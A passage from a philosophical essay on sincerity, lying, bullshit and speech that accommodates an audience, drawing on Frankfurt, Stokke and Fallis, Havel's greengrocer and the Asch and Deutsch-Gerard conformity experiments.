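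Moran agrees with Mellor about the cases but is more interested in why sincerity matters. He holds that a person speaks sincerely when he "presents himself as he takes himself to be". He argues that hearers value sincerity for more than access to the speaker's beliefs, which they can use as evidence. If that access were all that mattered, reading the speaker's mind would be at least as good as listening to him. Moran compares assertion with apology. A man's face may leave no doubt that he is sorry, but the person he hurt may still need to hear him say it, because by saying it he owns up to his remorse.

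Similarly, someone who tells a hearer something takes responsibility for giving her a reason to believe it, and must clarify or justify it if she asks. He can do this only for a belief he is aware of. Paul can't vouch for his buried suspicion, or explain its basis, because he doesn't know he has it. Moran concedes that sincerity might be worthless to hearers if people were typically mistaken about their own beliefs. If Schwitzgebel's worry is justified, sincerity is worth less when people talk about their deepest values than when they talk about the weather.

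In *Lying and Insincerity*, Andreas Stokke defends a "shallow" view of insincerity, according to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. On this view, a speaker is insincere if they say something while consciously believing the opposite, even if their unconscious beliefs support what they say. Stokke's reason is that we can hold people responsible for their conscious motives and explicit beliefs, but not for attitudes they are unaware of.

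Stokke's view usually agrees with Ridge's, but it has an advantage with speakers who don't think about their own minds. Eriksson notes that very young children, who don't yet understand what beliefs are, may be unable to speak sincerely if sincerity requires a belief about one's own state of mind. He is inclined to accept this, but it seems a serious drawback. A small child can consciously think that the dog is in the garden and say so. A philosopher who denies that beliefs exist doesn't believe that she has any, but she too can sincerely say that the kettle has boiled.

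Unnsteinsson (2023), in *How to Express Implicit Attitudes*, argues that unconscious attitudes can determine whether a speaker is sincere. In his example, a man tells the assistant who will buy Peg's birthday present, "A golden bathtub would be nice". He firmly believes that Peg should have one, but he would be ashamed of such an extravagant belief, so he tells himself that he is only making a suggestion. Unnsteinsson thinks that if the assistant buys a gold chaise longue instead, the assistant has misunderstood the man. Unnsteinsson reasons that a person who is trying to be sincere wants to express the attitude he actually has, so the man expresses his belief that Peg should have the bathtub.

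This reasoning is open to doubt. The man wants to express whatever attitude he has, but it doesn't follow that he wants to express a belief, since he would be embarrassed to discover that his attitude is a belief. The argument also applies only when the same words could naturally express either attitude. Unnsteinsson accepts that it doesn't extend to a speaker who disbelieves what he says, so it doesn't affect Paul's case.

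Chan and Kahane (2011), in *The Trouble with Being Sincere*, find the counterexamples to Searle's criterion persuasive but argue that its replacements have counterexamples too. They discuss four accounts of what makes an assertion insincere:

- The speaker does not express his belief in what he asserts.
- He does not believe that he believes it.
- He does not assent to it.
- He does not express any of these states of mind.

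The child and the philosopher who denies that beliefs exist suggest how the second account could fail. The pleaser raises a difficulty for the first. Her belief that the bridge is safe has no influence on what she says, so in a sense she isn't expressing it. Yet it seems too strong to call her assertion insincere for that reason alone, since she believes what she says and knows that she does.

### Misleading with a sincere statement

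A speaker can believe what she says, know that she believes it, and still intend to mislead. St Athanasius was rowing on a river when he met his persecutors, who did not recognise him and asked where the traitor Athanasius was. He replied, "Not far away". He believed his answer, but he must have realised that they would take him for someone else.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, indirect deception of this kind shows that believing what one says is not sufficient for sincerity. Belief may not be necessary either. For example, a woman known for exaggerating says that Lisa danced with every guy at the party, expecting her friend to conclude, correctly, that Lisa danced with many of them. She doesn't believe what she literally says, but she is trying to give her friend a true belief.

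To deal with Athanasius, Eriksson develops a more demanding criterion, which he calls "Sincerity as a Communicative Virtue". It has four conditions:

- The speaker believes that she is in the state of mind that she believes her words express.
- She wants the hearer to believe, on the basis of what she says, that she is in that state.
- She does not want the hearer to conclude from what she says that she is in a state she thinks she is not in.
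- She is properly justified in expressing the state that she thinks her words express.

Ridge's account supplies the first condition, and Eriksson, in the Swedish paper *Ärligt talat*, likewise treats it as necessary but not sufficient. The third condition rules out Athanasius, who wanted his pursuers to think that he did not know where Athanasius was. The fourth comes from the case of David, who has repeatedly promised his wife that he will stop being unfaithful and has broken the promise every time. Each time, he thinks he has the intention he expresses, but by now he should know better. Eriksson thinks it would be more reasonable to call David's promise sincere if he had just completed treatment and had grounds for thinking he could keep it.

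The fourth condition is the most questionable. One could equally say that David means it every time, but that his meaning it is worth little. Eriksson doesn't claim that his criterion is the only correct one, however. He compares the word "sincerity" with "meaning", which can refer to what a word means or to what a speaker means by it. He thinks that Searle's criterion is useful in the theory of speech acts, where it distinguishes speakers who have the state they express from those who don't, and that his own is better suited to praise and blame.

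### Sixty per cent confidence

Nadia thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the pharmacy opens on Sundays. When a neighbour asks, she says without qualification, "It's open on Sundays". Unlike Paul, she knows exactly how confident she is, but it is unclear whether her unqualified statement matches her state of mind.

If belief requires near-certainty, she doesn't believe what she says, so she is insincere by Searle's criterion. If Mandelkern and Dorst are right that people believe whatever follows from their best guess, she does believe it and is as sincere as Liam was about the Indian food. On Ridge's account, she is sincere if she regards a flat statement as a normal way of giving one's best guess, and insincere if she thinks it expresses a firm belief.

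Unnsteinsson uses a distinction from Kent Bach and Robert Harnish that explains how misunderstandings arise here. A speaker who means something assertively expresses a belief in it, while a speaker who means it suggestively conveys only that there is some reason, though not a sufficient one, to believe it. Nadia may intend only a suggestion, but her neighbour, who has a prescription to collect, is likely to hear a firm assertion. Eriksson's third condition is therefore the most helpful test, because it depends on whether Nadia wants the neighbour to think she is surer than she is.

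| Criterion | Paul, who wrongly thinks he believes what he says | The man who says he is a coward, unaware that he believes it | Nadia, who is 60 per cent confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having the belief expressed (Searle, and Eriksson's Sincerity as Showing) | Insincere | Sincere | Sincere if 60 per cent is enough for belief |
| Believing that one has the state one thinks one's words express (Ridge) | Sincere | Insincere | Depends on what she thinks a flat statement expresses |
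| Speaking in line with one's conscious attitudes (Stokke) | Sincere | Insincere | Unclear, since she neither firmly believes nor disbelieves it |
| Presenting oneself as one takes oneself to be (Moran) | Sincere | Insincere | Sincere if she takes herself to believe it |
| Sincerity as a Communicative Virtue (Eriksson) | Probably not sincere, since he ignores the evidence | Not sincere | Not sincere if she wants to seem surer than she is |

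### Is the pleaser sincere?

The pleaser who has gone through the calculations satisfies almost every criterion. She believes that the bridge is safe, knows that she believes it, has excellent grounds, and is happy for the chair to know all this. She might fail only Eriksson's third condition. If she wants the chair to think that she would have given a warning if the calculations had come out badly, she is trying to mislead the chair about herself. But if she thinks only about pleasing the chair, she meets this condition too.

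Bernard Williams, whom both Eriksson and Moran quote, thought that sincerity "at the most basic level is simply openness, a lack of inhibition". A sincere speaker comes out with what she believes, whereas an insincere one has to adjust what she says. This test is not dependable, because, as Eriksson points out, someone may spontaneously say that there is milk in the refrigerator while believing there is none. Still, the idea of adjustment fits the pleaser well and shows what is odd about her case. She has nothing to adjust on this occasion, because what she believes is also what the chair wants to hear, but she would have said the same thing if the calculations had come out badly.

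The criteria of sincerity compare each assertion separately with the speaker's attitudes at the time. They don't cover what she would have said if her beliefs had been different. So the pleaser can speak sincerely for years, as long as the bridges are sound, even though the chair's wishes determine what she says.

### Speaking when nobody expects belief

In some settings, hearers don't expect speakers to believe what they say. Moran imagines a student whose teacher asks him for the causes of the American Civil War. The lectures played down the role of slavery, and the student finds them unconvincing, but he competently repeats their explanation. Williams held that insincere assertions always aim to misinform the hearer about either the facts or the speaker's beliefs. Moran calls the student's answer insincere but denies that it has either aim, since the teacher wants to know only whether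 the student has understood the lectures.

Eriksson thinks it is a mistake to call the student insincere. It would be very strange for the teacher to accuse him of insincerity, and just as strange to praise the sincerity of a second student whom the lectures had convinced. She believes what she says, but she would have given the same answer even if she hadn't believed it. Using Ridge's distinction between insincerity and mere non-sincerity, we can naturally describe both students as neither sincere nor insincere in their answers.

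The second student resembles the pleaser, because each would have said the same thing whatever they believed. But their audiences understand their words differently. The teacher knows that an exam answer need not reveal what the student thinks about the war, while the chair assumes that an engineer believes the verdict she gives.

Philosophers sometimes publish arguments for conclusions they don't believe. Alexandra Plakias argued in 2019 that this isn't intrinsically wrong. The same year, Zach Barnett discussed why the practice might be widespread, or ought to be. Philosophers disagree so much that it may be irrational for them to believe their own controversial views, but defending those views without believing them would seem insincere. Barnett's solution is that a philosopher can sincerely hold the view that seems right to her when she sets aside others' disagreement.

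Moran's distinction between asserting something and telling someone something suggests a simpler answer. When a speaker tells a hearer something, she asks the hearer to believe her. When she guides the hearer through a proof or speaks in a formal debate, she may hope that her reasons will convince, but the hearer can assess them without knowing what she thinks. A philosopher who argues for a thesis she doubts likewise has to answer objections, as the debater in Marsili's example does, but she isn't asking readers to take her word for the conclusion.

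This defence covers her thesis but not everything else in the article. Readers have to trust her when she reports that a manuscript contains a certain passage or that an experiment had forty participants, and it would be insincere to write these things without believing them. Even the thesis can mislead readers who take its publication as a sign of what an expert has concluded. They are less likely than the teacher to realise that she need not believe it, so it would help if she mentioned her doubts.

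### Sincerity without inquiry

Sincerity doesn't require a speaker to find out whether what she says is true. A receptionist at the engineering company has never seen the calculations, but everyone she works with says the bridge is safe, and she believes them. When a visitor asks, she says it is safe. On the accounts of Searle, Ridge, Stokke and Moran, her answer is sincere whether or not the bridge is sound. If it collapses, she can still truthfully say she was being honest. *Honesty and the Truth* makes the same point about people who say they are being completely honest and then turn out to be wrong, though it argues that ideal honesty also requires expressing the truth.

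People sometimes use "sincerity" more broadly. *On sincerity* associates it with something like truth-seeking, extended from a person's beliefs to everything she does. Williams instead treated accuracy as a separate virtue. Pocius (2020), in *Truthfulness*, quotes his description of truthfulness as including wanting to know the truth and trying to find it out, as well as telling it to others. Keeping sincerity separate from accuracy makes it easier to describe the receptionist, who is open about what she thinks but has not tried to check it.

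Eriksson's fourth condition is an exception because it requires justification. But the receptionist may meet even that condition, since agreement among an engineering company's staff is normally good evidence about a bridge. Her colleagues might call the bridge safe only because the chair likes to hear it. If she has no reason to suspect this, she is still sincere when she repeats their claim to the visitor.

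## How does accommodating speech differ from lying and bullshit?

As long as the bridges are sound, the pleaser meets nearly every criterion of sincerity. She isn't lying, because liars say what they believe to be false. Her fault looks more like bullshit, Frankfurt's term for speech without concern for whether it is true. But a person can bullshit or try to please an audience without doing the other.

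### Frankfurt and the run-over dog

*On bullshit* (Frankfurt, 1988) approaches the idea of bullshit through an anecdote about the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. In the 1930s his friend Fania Pascal was in a nursing home after having her tonsils out. When he called, she croaked that she felt just like a run-over dog. He was disgusted and told her that she didn't know what a run-over dog feels like.

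Frankfurt suspects that Wittgenstein may have been joking, but he takes the story at face value. As Frankfurt reconstructs it, the objection was that Pascal described her condition without trying to get the description right. He regards this "indifference to how things really are" as the essence of bullshit. Pascal wasn't lying, as she would have been if she had felt fine, and she hadn't made a mistake, even a careless one.

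The Practical Ethics blog post *The weaponization of bullshit* (2022) defends Pascal by arguing that her figure of speech was perfectly comprehensible. This is fair to her, though Frankfurt himself calls Wittgenstein's reaction absurdly intolerant. A more serious problem is that the example doesn't fit the rest of Frankfurt's theory. He says bullshitters always try to deceive people about what they are up to, but Pascal was hiding nothing, since no visitor would have thought she had investigated what dogs feel.

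Frankfurt's Fourth of July orator is a better example. He talks bombastically about how the Founding Fathers, under divine guidance, created a new beginning for mankind. He wants his audience to think of him as a patriot, and he doesn't care what they believe about the Founders or God's part in American history.

A liar has to keep track of the truth and make his falsehood fit the facts around it. The engineer who lies about the bridge must keep his story consistent with the inspection dates and whatever else his listeners know. A bullshitter has more freedom, since he can make up the surrounding facts too. Both pretend to be trying to communicate the truth. The liar hides that he wants people to believe something false, while the bullshitter hides that he doesn't much care whether his words are true, though they may well be. Frankfurt compares bullshit to a counterfeit, which can be an exact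 copy and is faulty only because of how it was made.

Of the four engineers, the bluffer fits this description best. Frankfurt thinks people can't avoid bullshit when they have to talk about things they know too little about, and an engineer who must give a verdict on a bridge he hasn't checked is in that position.

Frankfurt concludes that bullshit is "a greater enemy of the truth than lies are". A liar still attends to the facts, if only to misrepresent them, whereas someone who says whatever suits him may lose the habit of attending to them. Frankfurt offers no evidence for this psychological prediction. People crossing a bridge might be safer relying on a bluffer who says it is sound without checking, and is right whenever it is, than on a competent engineer who always reports the opposite of what the calculations show.

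Frankfurt's original essay places the bullshitter on neither the side of the true nor the side of the false, which suggests that nobody can lie and bullshit at once. *Bullshitters and Ordinary Liars* (Stokke and Fallis, 2025) reports that Frankfurt later accepted that people can do both. He presumed that advertisers generally decide what to say without caring what the truth is. If they happen to know something bad about the product and say the opposite, they are lying as well as bullshitting, because they know the truth but still don't care about it.

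### Obscure bullshit and accurate bullshit

Frankfurt made that concession in a reply to the political philosopher G. A. Cohen, who was interested in the obscure prose that some academics write. In *Deeper into Bullshit*, Cohen says he found that Frankfurt's proposal about the essence of bullshit worked badly for such prose. He first wrote up his examples as objections to Frankfurt, then decided that there were two species of bullshit.

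Cohen describes a kind of bullshit in which the text is unclear and nobody could make it clear. The writer's state of mind doesn't matter, so a sincere person can produce it. One sign of it is that adding or removing a "not" leaves the text just as plausible. For example, "Structure is the memory of load" sounds about as convincing as "Structure is not the memory of load". Frankfurt agreed that this kind of bullshit exists alongside the kind he described.

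"The bridge is safe" is clear, so none of the four engineers produces bullshit of Cohen's kind. But obscurity can help someone who wants to please. If half the board wants to open the bridge and the other half wants to wait, an engineer may satisfy both halves by saying that "safety is a journey."

Bullshit can also be accurate. *What's Wrong with Bullshit* (2024) argues that the leading accounts fail to cover "truth-tracking" bullshit, such as a graph that presents correct figures in a deceptive way. Its maker may have worked hard to get the figures right. Similarly, when the chair asks whether the bridge is safe, an engineer might reply that her team has inspected all 212 bolts in the deck. She has counted the bolts and would not have given a number she was unsure of, but she doesn't care whether her answer helps anyone find out if the bridge is safe.

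### Indifference to the inquiry

Stokke and Fallis first proposed a revision of Frankfurt's account in 2017, and it can handle the bolts example. They take bullshit to be indifference towards inquiry, the cooperative project of sharing true information through conversation. An inquiry consists of smaller questions, called questions under discussion, such as "Is the bridge safe?" The engineer who talks about bolts cares whether her sentence is true, but not whether it helps to answer that question.

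The revision also has to distinguish bullshit from ordinary lying. Stokke and Fallis test it on four cases:

- Jerry would rather watch television than go to Ben's house for dinner, so he tells Ben that he is having dinner with his mother.
- A stranger asks some children the way to the library, and they send him in the wrong direction for the fun of it.
- A Fourth of July orator tells the story of George Washington and the cherry tree in order to look patriotic, although her research has convinced her that it is false.
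- Louise tells Tom, who is going to Chicago, that it is always raining there at this time of year. She believes the opposite but wants to sell him an umbrella.

Everyone in these examples is lying. The children are not bullshitting, because they want to say something false and so they care whether it is false. St Augustine thought that only lies like theirs, told for the pleasure of deceiving, were real lies. The orator is both lying and bullshitting. Jerry seems to be only lying, but it is harder to say whether Louise is both lying and bullshitting.

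The 2017 account implies that she isn't. The sentence "Louise wants to answer the question with something she believes to be false" is ambiguous. It could mean that she wants her answer to be false, whatever it is, which is true of the children but not of Louise. It could also mean that she wants to give a particular answer, that it always rains in Chicago, and believes this answer to be false, which is true of Louise. She cares how she and Tom settle the question about the weather, so she isn't indifferent to the inquiry. The orator has no such interest in Washington's childhood, and would tell any story that made her look patriotic.

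In their 2025 paper, Stokke and Fallis explore a different idea, on which Louise is bullshitting as well as lying. A speaker S is not guided by the truth in saying p if two conditionals hold:

- If S believed that p is true, S would say p for reasons R.
- If S believed that p is false, S would say p for the same reasons R.

Louise would talk about the rain to sell the umbrella, whatever she thought about the weather. Jerry would also say he was having dinner with his mother whether or not it was true, but his reasons would probably differ. If it were true, he would say it for that reason. Stokke and Fallis support this distinction by comparing how people could rebuke the two speakers. Even if Louise believed what she said, someone could complain, "You're just saying that to sell the umbrella!" It would be odd to complain that Jerry was just trying to get out of dinner if his mother really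 was expecting him.

The contrast between Jerry and Louise is delicate, because Stokke and Fallis concede that Jerry is arguably bullshitting too if his overriding aim is to avoid the dinner. But the two conditionals describe the pleaser exactly, so she is not guided by the truth even when she says what she knows.

Other definitions are more lenient toward her. The linguist Jörg Meibauer defines bullshit as insincere assertion by someone who has only a loose concern for the truth, hides this, and expresses more certainty than is warranted. The bluffer meets all these conditions. But the pleaser who has gone through the calculations believes her verdict and has good grounds for her certainty, so she probably isn't bullshitting by this definition.

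### What determines the speaker's words

Since accommodating speech depends on what the audience will accept or welcome, the speaker would say something else if the audience wanted to hear something else. If she changed her mind while the audience's wishes stayed the same, her words would stay the same too. (Philosophers of language also use "accommodation" for the way hearers quietly take on board whatever a remark presupposes, which is a different matter.)

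Whether a speaker is lying depends on whether her words match her beliefs on that occasion, so accommodating speech may or may not be a lie. When the chair wants to hear "safe", the pleaser says so however the calculations came out, which means she lies if they came out badly and tells the truth if they came out well.

Bullshitters may not be trying to give anyone what they want. The bluffer wants to sound competent, and the best way to do so might be to tell a chair who is eager to open the bridge that it is a death trap. On Frankfurt's account, bullshitters also conceal what they are doing, whereas people can accommodate an audience openly. Moran's student, who repeats the lecturer's explanation of the Civil War without believing it, hides nothing from the teacher.

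Accommodating speakers can be very careful. Frankfurt observes that advertising, public relations and politics employ skilled people who use market research, opinion polls and psychological testing to get every word right. They may not care whether the words are true, but they need to be right about how the audience will receive them. The pleaser likewise must judge well what the chair wants.

### The greengrocer's slogan

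In communist Czechoslovakia, people often had to accommodate the authorities. The playwright Václav Havel's 1978 essay *The Power of the Powerless* describes a greengrocer who puts the slogan "Workers of the world, unite!" in his window among the onions and carrots. His employer's headquarters delivered the poster with the vegetables, and he displays it because everyone does and because refusing could get him into trouble. He is indifferent to what it says, and nobody reads it to find out what he thinks. A woman who stopped at the window could say whether he had tomatoes, but she probably wouldn't have noticed the slogan.

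The slogan is a call to action, so it is neither true nor false, and the greengrocer asserts nothing by displaying it. Even if the poster had said "The workers of the world are united", he would not be asserting that, on most accounts of assertion. He wouldn't intend the poster as a reason for anyone to think he believes it, and nobody would ask him "How do you know?" or reproach him if the workers turned out to be divided. But if an inspector asked whether he agreed with the poster and he said yes, he would be making an assertion, and he would be lying if he thought the poster was false.

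Havel thinks the slogan does carry a message for the greengrocer's superiors and potential informers. The message is that the greengrocer knows what he must do, behaves as expected and therefore has a right to be left in peace. The message is true, but he doesn't seem to assert it. On Marsili's definition, a speaker asserts a proposition only if he uses an expression with that content, and the poster mentions neither the greengrocer nor his obedience. Havel says the man would be ashamed to display a poster saying "I am afraid and therefore unquestioningly obedient". The official slogan lets him show his obedience without stating it. It also helps him hide his fear from himself, since he can always ask what is wrong with the workers of the world uniting.

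His superiors know why the poster is there, so it isn't bullshit in Frankfurt's main sense, which requires concealment. It is closer to what British servicemen called "bull", meaning pointless ceremonial such as turning out the guard and marching past with eyes right. Frankfurt discusses this usage and explains that such tasks have little to do with the real purpose of the organisation that demands them.

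Havel nevertheless says that people like the greengrocer "live within a lie". They do not have to believe the official ideology, but they must behave as though they did, or at least tolerate it in silence. The woman who ignored the greengrocer's slogan may have hung a similar one in her office corridor an hour earlier. Nobody reads either slogan, but along with thousands of others, they remind everyone what the authorities expect. Each person who complies makes it harder for the next person to refuse. If everyone complies, nobody can tell from the shop windows how many people disagree.

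Havel then imagines that the greengrocer stops displaying slogans and begins to say what he thinks. His superiors move him to the warehouse and cut his pay. He can no longer expect a holiday in Bulgaria, and his children may be denied higher education. Most of the people who punish him act without conviction, under the same pressures that once made him put up the poster. So accommodation can do serious harm even when it deceives nobody about what a particular person believes.

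### Going along with a claim

Much everyday accommodation is harmless. The difference between acceptance and belief, on which Stalnaker's common ground depends, helps explain why. To accept a proposition is to treat it as true for some purpose, which a person can do while doubting or disbelieving it.

Suppose the chair opens a planning meeting by saying, "Let's take it that the bridge is safe and choose an opening day." An engineer who has doubts about the bridge suggests Monday, because the mayor is free then. For the purposes of the meeting, she has accepted that the bridge is safe. She misleads nobody, because everyone understands that the meeting is about dates and that they can't infer her view of the bridge from her suggestion.

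The "bull sessions" that Frankfurt describes work in a similar way. Friends talking about religion, politics or sex try out opinions to hear how they sound and how others react. They all understand that a speaker may not believe what he says. Like bullshit, this talk is partly free of concern for truth, but the speakers don't hide that.

Now suppose the chair asks the doubtful engineer, "It is safe, isn't it?" She says, "Yes, it's safe." The people at the meeting were already taking the bridge's safety for granted, so her answer adds nothing to the common ground on that point. But she has presented the claim as her own view, and the chair will think she believes it. If she still only accepts it without believing it, she has misled the chair.

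Keiser (2019), in *The Limits of Acceptance*, credits Stokke with showing how Stalnaker's framework can accommodate insincere speech. But a list of the propositions everyone accepts would not distinguish the engineer's suggestion about Monday from her answer to the chair. We also need to know what the others think she believes. Listeners can misjudge this even when nobody is dishonest. For example, a contractor who arrives late might hear the engineer planning Monday's opening and conclude that she has approved the bridge. She could prevent the misunderstanding by saying "if it's safe".

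### A test with two factors

You can't tell from one remark whether a speaker is accommodating her audience, because that depends on what she would have said in other circumstances, but you might be able to tell from a series of remarks. Conformity experiments apply this idea to people, and the Bullshit Index compares the claims of language models with their beliefs. The following test is an illustration with invented numbers.

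An engineer assesses many bridges and must call each one either "safe" or "unsafe". Her calculations convince her that some are safe and others are unsafe. In each group, the chair sometimes wants to hear "safe" and sometimes "unsafe", perhaps because a delay would suit the budget. An observer records how often she says "safe" in each of the four situations.

Suppose that when she believes a bridge is safe, she says so 95 per cent of the time if the chair wants to hear it and 70 per cent of the time if not. When she believes it is unsafe, she still says "safe" 30 per cent of the time if the chair wants to hear it, and 5 per cent if not. The effect of her belief is the difference it makes when the chair's wish stays the same:

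95 − 30 = 65 and 70 − 5 = 65

The effect of the chair's wish is the difference it makes when her belief stays the same:

95 − 70 = 25 and 30 − 5 = 25

Her belief therefore makes a difference of 65 percentage points, and the chair's wish makes a difference of 25. She mostly says what she thinks, but the chair has some influence. The table compares her with four simpler speakers.

| How often the speaker says "safe" | Believes safe, chair wants "safe" | Believes safe, chair wants "unsafe" | Believes unsafe, chair wants "safe" | Believes unsafe, chair wants "unsafe" | Effect of belief | Effect of chair's wish |
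|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer in the example | 95% | 70% | 30% | 5% | 65 | 25 |
| Sincere speaker | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100 | 0 |
| Fully accommodating speaker | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 | 100 |
| Speaker who always lies | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | −100 | 0 |
| Scripted speaker, who always says "safe" | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

What the constant liar says depends on her beliefs as much as what the sincere speaker says, but in the opposite direction, which fits Frankfurt's claim that liars respond to the truth. People who knew she always lied could learn what she thought by reversing whatever she said. The fully accommodating speaker says what she believes in half of the situations, but only because the chair happens to want to hear it. When she believes the bridge is safe and the chair wants to hear "safe", she is indistinguishable from the sincere speaker and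 the scripted one.

The test also shows how much the chair can learn from a verdict. Suppose the engineer is equally likely to believe that a bridge is safe or unsafe. If she says "safe" when the chair wants to hear it, the probability that she believes it is 95/(95 + 30), or 76 per cent. If she says it when the chair wants to hear "unsafe", the probability is 70/(70 + 5), or about 93 per cent, so an unwelcome verdict is better evidence of what she believes. With a fully accommodating engineer, the probability stays at 50 per cent. Kotzee describes sharing a truth as doing the hearer the favour of passing on useful information. The fully accommodating engineer doesn't do the chair this favour even when she is right, because the chair could have predicted her verdict without asking.

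Average effects can hide whether a speaker ever says what she doesn't believe. Suppose one engineer says "safe" whenever she believes it or the chair wants to hear it, while another says it only when both are true. For each engineer, belief and the chair's wish both have an average effect of 50 percentage points. But the first sometimes calls a bridge safe when she thinks it is dangerous, and the second never does. Researchers therefore have to compare how often each engineer says "safe" under all four combinations of belief and wish.

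### What the test can miss

The test records what people say but not why they say it. Suppose a contractor has bribed an engineer to convince the public that a bridge is safe. The engineer says "safe" whatever he believes and whatever the chair wants, so both effects are zero. On the test, he looks the same as someone who reads "safe" from a card without thinking about the bridge. Yet when he thinks the bridge is dangerous, he is trying to make people believe something false. Jerry raises the same problem, because he would mention dinner with his mother whether or not he was having it. Stokke and Fallis can distinguish him from Louise only by asking about each speaker's reasons. An observer would also have to find out what the bribed engineer was trying to achieve.

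The test also can't show whether anyone is misled. A student who always gives the explanation the teacher wants would get the same results as the fully accommodating engineer, though the teacher knows what the student is doing.

A further difficulty is that the chair's wish may be evidence about the bridge. Suppose the engineer is 60 per cent confident that it is safe. She knows that the chair has read an inspection report which she hasn't seen. In her experience, the chair wants to open 90 per cent of safe bridges but only 30 per cent of unsafe ones. When she learns that the chair wants to open this one, her confidence should rise to

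(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.54 / 0.66

or about 82 per cent. If the chair doesn't want to open it, her confidence should fall to about 18 per cent. She could reasonably say "safe" in one case and "unsafe" in the other without any desire to please. An observer who had recorded her beliefs before she learned of the chair's wish would wrongly conclude that she was accommodating the chair.

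One solution is to make sure that the chair's wish has nothing to do with the bridge's condition, and that the engineer knows this. For example, the chair might want to open the bridge only because the mayor is about to go on holiday. Another solution is to record what the engineer believes after she has learned of the wish. But this would miss an engineer who persuades herself that the bridge is safe because the chair wants it to be. She would believe what she said by the time anyone asked, so the test would count her as sincere.

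## What do people do when truth and group approval conflict?

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch put people in a room where they could see the right answer to an easy question but heard everyone else give a wrong one. As in the two-factor test, the group's answer varied while the facts stayed the same. *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (Asch, 1956) fully describes the procedure and what his subjects told him afterwards.

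In Asch's experiment, male students sat in two rows in a classroom and said which of three lines matched a standard line. All but one were working for Asch, and on 12 of the 18 trials, which he called critical, these confederates unanimously chose a wrong line. The real subject sat next to last, so he heard nearly all of their answers before his turn. The errors were large. On the first critical trial the group matched a 3-inch standard line with a 3¾-inch line, and later it was wrong by as much as 1¾ inches.

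The 123 subjects gave wrong answers on 36.8 per cent of the critical trials. Another 37 students, who wrote down their judgements without hearing anyone else's, were wrong on 0.7 per cent. The subjects also made almost no mistakes on the six trials in which the group was right.

Individual subjects varied widely around the average. About a quarter never went along with the group, and slightly more than a quarter did so on at least eight of the twelve trials. Only six subjects went along every time, so 95 per cent contradicted the group at least once. According to the British Psychological Society, Richard Griggs surveyed 20 textbooks and found that 16 reported that about three-quarters of the subjects had followed the group at least once, but none mentioned the 95 per cent.

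The group also had much less influence when it wasn't unanimous. Asch reported in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Scientific American, 1955) that subjects with one truthful partner made only about a quarter as many errors as those facing a unanimous group.

### Doubting one's eyes and hiding what one sees

Asch interviewed each subject straight after the session and found that people who had given the same wrong answers had done so for different reasons. A very few insisted they had always picked the line that looked right to them. Asch doubted that the group had changed how the lines looked. He thought it more likely that these subjects had tried to see what the others saw, become confused, and adopted the group's judgement without noticing.

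Other subjects saw the lines correctly but decided their own judgment must be wrong. One 20-year-old, who made ten errors, had poor coordination and expected to do badly in physical tests. His own choice often still looked better to him than the group's, but he "figured they were right". A third kind of subject did not think the group knew better but went along to avoid standing out. One said his main concern had been to merge into the group.

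Only the third kind were clearly insincere. If a subject said "line 1" because he thought eight people were more likely to be right than he was, he was saying what he believed, even though it wasn't what he saw. Other subjects became convinced that the group was right but kept reporting what they saw because they thought the experiment required it. By Searle's criterion, they were insincere if they were asserting that the line they named was the right length, since they believed it wasn't. But they seem to have understood their answers as reports of how the lines looked to them, and those reports were honest. The error rate therefore doesn't measure insincerity, since some subjects who gave wrong answers believed them.

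The interviews also have weaknesses. Asch called his categories provisional, and many subjects gave mixed or contradictory reasons. When he asked 58 of them how often they had answered against their own first choice, nearly all who had yielded gave too low a number, and some who had yielded ten times reported only two. Ordinary forgetting should have produced some overestimates too, so Asch suspected that they did not want to admit how often they had yielded.

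One 18-year-old, who also made ten errors, thought the others were just copying the first speaker, and he went along with amused contempt. When Asch asked why he had joined in the farce instead of exposing it, he said he wasn't certain it was a farce and wanted to protect himself in case he was wrong. Asch saw in this "the core of one kind of cynicism".

### Evidence and pressure

In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard named two of the influences at work in Asch's classroom. Informational influence is influence to accept what one learns from others "as evidence about reality". Normative influence is influence to conform to others' positive expectations, those that people feel good about fulfilling and bad about disappointing. A person who changes her estimate of a length because a reliable instrument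 gives a different reading is under informational influence only. Someone who says what he disbelieves to avoid ridicule is under normative influence.

Private answers should separate normative influence from informational influence. If nobody can tell who gave an answer, no one risks disapproval by giving an unpopular one, but the other people's answers are just as good evidence as before. The drop in errors from public to private answers therefore estimates the normative influence. If people answering privately still make more errors than people who judge alone, the difference estimates the informational influence.

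Deutsch and Gerard tested 101 students in variations of Asch's experiment. Each student judged one series of lines in view and another from memory, with 24 critical trials in total. In the face-to-face version, three accomplices announced their answers aloud. In the anonymous version, students sat behind partitions and pressed buttons, while lights on a panel showed what they took to be other students' choices. Some students also wrote down their own judgement before learning what the others had chosen.

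| Condition | Average errors in the group's direction, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Face to face | 7.08 |
| Anonymous | 5.92 |
| Anonymous, after writing a judgement on a pad and before erasing it | 3.90 |
| Anonymous, after writing a judgement on an unsigned sheet | 1.37 |
| Anonymous, after writing a judgement on a signed sheet for the experimenter | 1.38 |
| Anonymous, with a prize for the most accurate groups | 12.47 |

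Anonymity reduced errors by only about a sixth, which suggests that most of the influence was informational. But questionnaires afterwards showed that many students had not realised their answers were anonymous, so the comparison probably underestimates normative influence. According to Macmillan's *Effects of Others’ Examples and Opinions*, Asch thought that normative influence had mattered more than informational influence in his own experiments.

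The effect of writing is hard to explain if people only weigh evidence. A student who wrote "line 3" on a pad he was about to wipe clean learned just as much from the lights as one who wrote nothing, yet he followed them less often. Deutsch and Gerard think that people also feel some pressure to be true to their own judgement, and that writing it down strengthens that pressure. The note may also have stopped students from misremembering their first judgement.

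Deutsch and Gerard promised theatre tickets to every member of the five groups, out of twenty, that made the fewest errors. Each wrong answer therefore hurt the group's chances, but students made more than twice as many errors as in the ordinary anonymous condition. Seven of the 15 students who were offered the prize mentioned feeling an obligation to the others, and none did in the ordinary anonymous condition. Deutsch and Gerard attribute the increase to normative influence. Some of it might be informational, because a student may trust the others more when the others are trying to win a prize. Deutsch and Gerard considered this but thought it was obvious in both conditions that the others were trying to be accurate.

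### A franc for each correct answer

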